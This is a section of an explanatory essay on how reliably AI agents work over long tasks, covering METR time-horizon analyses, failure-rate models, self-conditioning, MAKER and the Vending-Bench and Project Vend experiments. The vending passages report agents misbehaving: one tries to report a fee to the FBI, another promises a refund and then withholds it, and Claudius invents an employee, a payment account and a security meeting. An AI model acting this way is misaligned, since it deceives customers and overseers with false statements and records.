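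The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

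The horizons may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, while the companies' figures implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The two kinds of figure don't measure quite the same thing, because real requests are vaguer than test tasks and some may be impossible for anyone. Still, the gap is huge, and the judgement camp would expect shorter horizons on ordinary work, since METR's main tasks all have answers that a program can score.

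### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's early results fit LeCun's formula rather well if each step is a minute of human work. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

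The model predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%. That ratio is 25%, and Ord considered the difference from the prediction within the margin of error. For 99% success, tasks would have to be about 70 times shorter than for 50%.

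Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks in which any failure is fatal, and that agents were bad at recovering from their mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took 1.5 hours and still on more than 20% at 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, the second figure would be about 0.4%. (Ord's paper says 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so people beat the model by even more than he thought.)

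By 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Another analyst, Hamilton, had fitted curves of the form

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

to the data, where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the scale, and κ is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton got about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. An agent with κ = 0.7 that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 32% of two-hour tasks instead of 25%. Ord concluded that agents' failure rates probably do fall during a task.

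Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't establish this either. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The agent then succeeds on 41% of four-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 41% at four hours would imply 17% at eight. The agent's failure rate doesn't fall during any task, but it appears to because almost all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones. Zhao proves that curves of the kinds METR and Hamilton fitted can never rule out a failure rate that *rises* within each task. Ord raised the possibility of such mixing in a 2025 footnote.

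In METR's data, success rates vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many tasks seem to be ones the agent either can or can't do.

Zhao also tested whether the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps always lowered accuracy on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Much of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of material in the prompt. A long task can therefore be harder from its first step, before any error can spread. To find out whether errors spread or get repaired, researchers have to examine what happens during the runs.

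### The effect of seeing one's own mistakes

In September 2025, Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* on a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word in a list. In every turn it receives some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn got much worse over many turns, although the work never got harder.

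To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they filled it with correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so a long record does some harm by itself. When they put in wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as they added more. They call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*, and larger models without extended reasoning showed it too.

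This makes sense because the most likely continuation of a page full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had suggested the same explanation after finding that models predicted the last digit of a product better when the earlier digits were correct. This effect differs from the self-correction blind spot, in which a model fails to fix an error it has made, because here the old error makes new ones more likely. LeCun's formula, which keeps e constant, is therefore too optimistic about what happens after the first mistake.

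Reasoning models didn't show the effect, and their accuracy stayed about the same however many wrong answers the researchers put in the record. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed over 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. The effect depends on how developers train a model, so it isn't inherent to systems that write one token at a time.

### Noticing a push off topic

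A model can sometimes correct course partway through an answer, even while its internal activity is still being pushed off topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday things, such as how to organise a closet. At every token of each answer, they added a pattern to the model's internal activity that pushed it towards an unrelated topic. When asked how to calculate a probability, Llama-3.3-70B began listing positions of the human body, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again on probability.

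This was rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8% of all its answers. The other four models, all smaller, improved this way less than 1% of the time. These figures leave out answers that drifted back to the subject without openly restarting, so the true recovery rate may be higher. Without the push, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart, so the restarts weren't just a habit of writing "wait".

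Off-topic text alone could trigger a correction, even with no interference for the model to detect. When McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of off-topic answers into a fresh run with no push, the model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching runs under the push. Restarts succeeded about 95% of the time without the push and about 50% with it, so the push that caused the errors also made the model worse at repairing them.

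In another control, the researchers gave the model an ordinary on-topic opening and then applied the push. The rest of the answer scored 30 points for relevance, compared with 9 with no opening. Text that followed the model's own restarts scored 55, so the model's own correction seems to help more than on-topic text does in general. But the comparison apparently used only cases in which the restart had gone well, which would exaggerate the difference.

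Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was drifting raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share of answers that improved from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but those restarts were no more likely to succeed, so counting corrections can overstate a model's ability to correct itself.

### A million steps without an error

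In November 2025 Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took von Neumann's approach to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A solution for N discs takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 discs.

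MAKER gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, which saw only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. Without a long record of earlier work, the copy had no old mistakes to imitate. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away replies that were too long or badly formatted, since such replies are more likely to be wrong.

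The model made an error on about 0.2% of moves, which would mean some 2,100 errors over the whole puzzle. If an answer is right with probability p and needs a lead of k votes, the chance that a wrong answer wins the vote is at most about

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$$

We'd expect about four errors in the whole run with a lead of two votes, but with a lead of three, the chance of even one is below 1%. MAKER finished the run without an error.

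The calculation assumes independent errors, so the puzzle must have had few positions that most copies got wrong. If the most common answer had been wrong for one move in 10,000, the system would have made about 100 mistakes no matter how many votes it took.

The task also suited the method unusually well. Each position has only one right move under the rule, and copies that agree give identical answers, so a simple program can count the votes. The current position contains everything that matters about the past. People supplied the strategy, which is the part that takes insight. MAKER is excellent evidence that errors don't have to pile up over a long run, but to use it for research, someone would first have to divide the research into a million small questions, each with one clear answer.

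### Running a vending machine

Business decisions are harder to divide up, and the consequences of a bad one can take weeks to appear. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. An agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. No single task was difficult, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens.

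Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, more than the $844 of the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, and every model failed in some runs. Typically, the agent assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, and tried to stock the machine. When that failed, it decided something had gone badly wrong instead of waiting a day. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

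The agents rarely recovered from such episodes. The breakdowns showed no clear link to when a model's memory filled up, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause. An agent would base everything it did next on a small false belief, much as the self-conditioning experiments suggest.

Later models mostly stayed on track. In *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates running a vending business for a year, Gemini 3 Pro averaged a final balance of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 the following February. Andon Labs thought a good strategy could make about $63,000, so even models that stay coherent for a year are still far from running the business well. Opus 4.6 also told a customer that a refund was on its way and then decided not to send it. The agent was pursuing its goal of making money quite consistently, so this wasn't a case of errors piling up.

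In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers for unusual requests and refused improper ones, but it lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also recognised one error but soon repeated it. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

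A stranger failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When told this, it became annoyed and threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried several times to email Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that the date was 1 April. It recorded a meeting with security that never took place, where it was told that somebody had made it believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius recovered by inventing this false explanation, and went back to normal work. Anthropic couldn't say why the episode had started or exactly how it ended.

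In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, with better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required it to look up prices and delivery times before it promised anything to a customer.

Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, to keep it disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. Both also supported a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.
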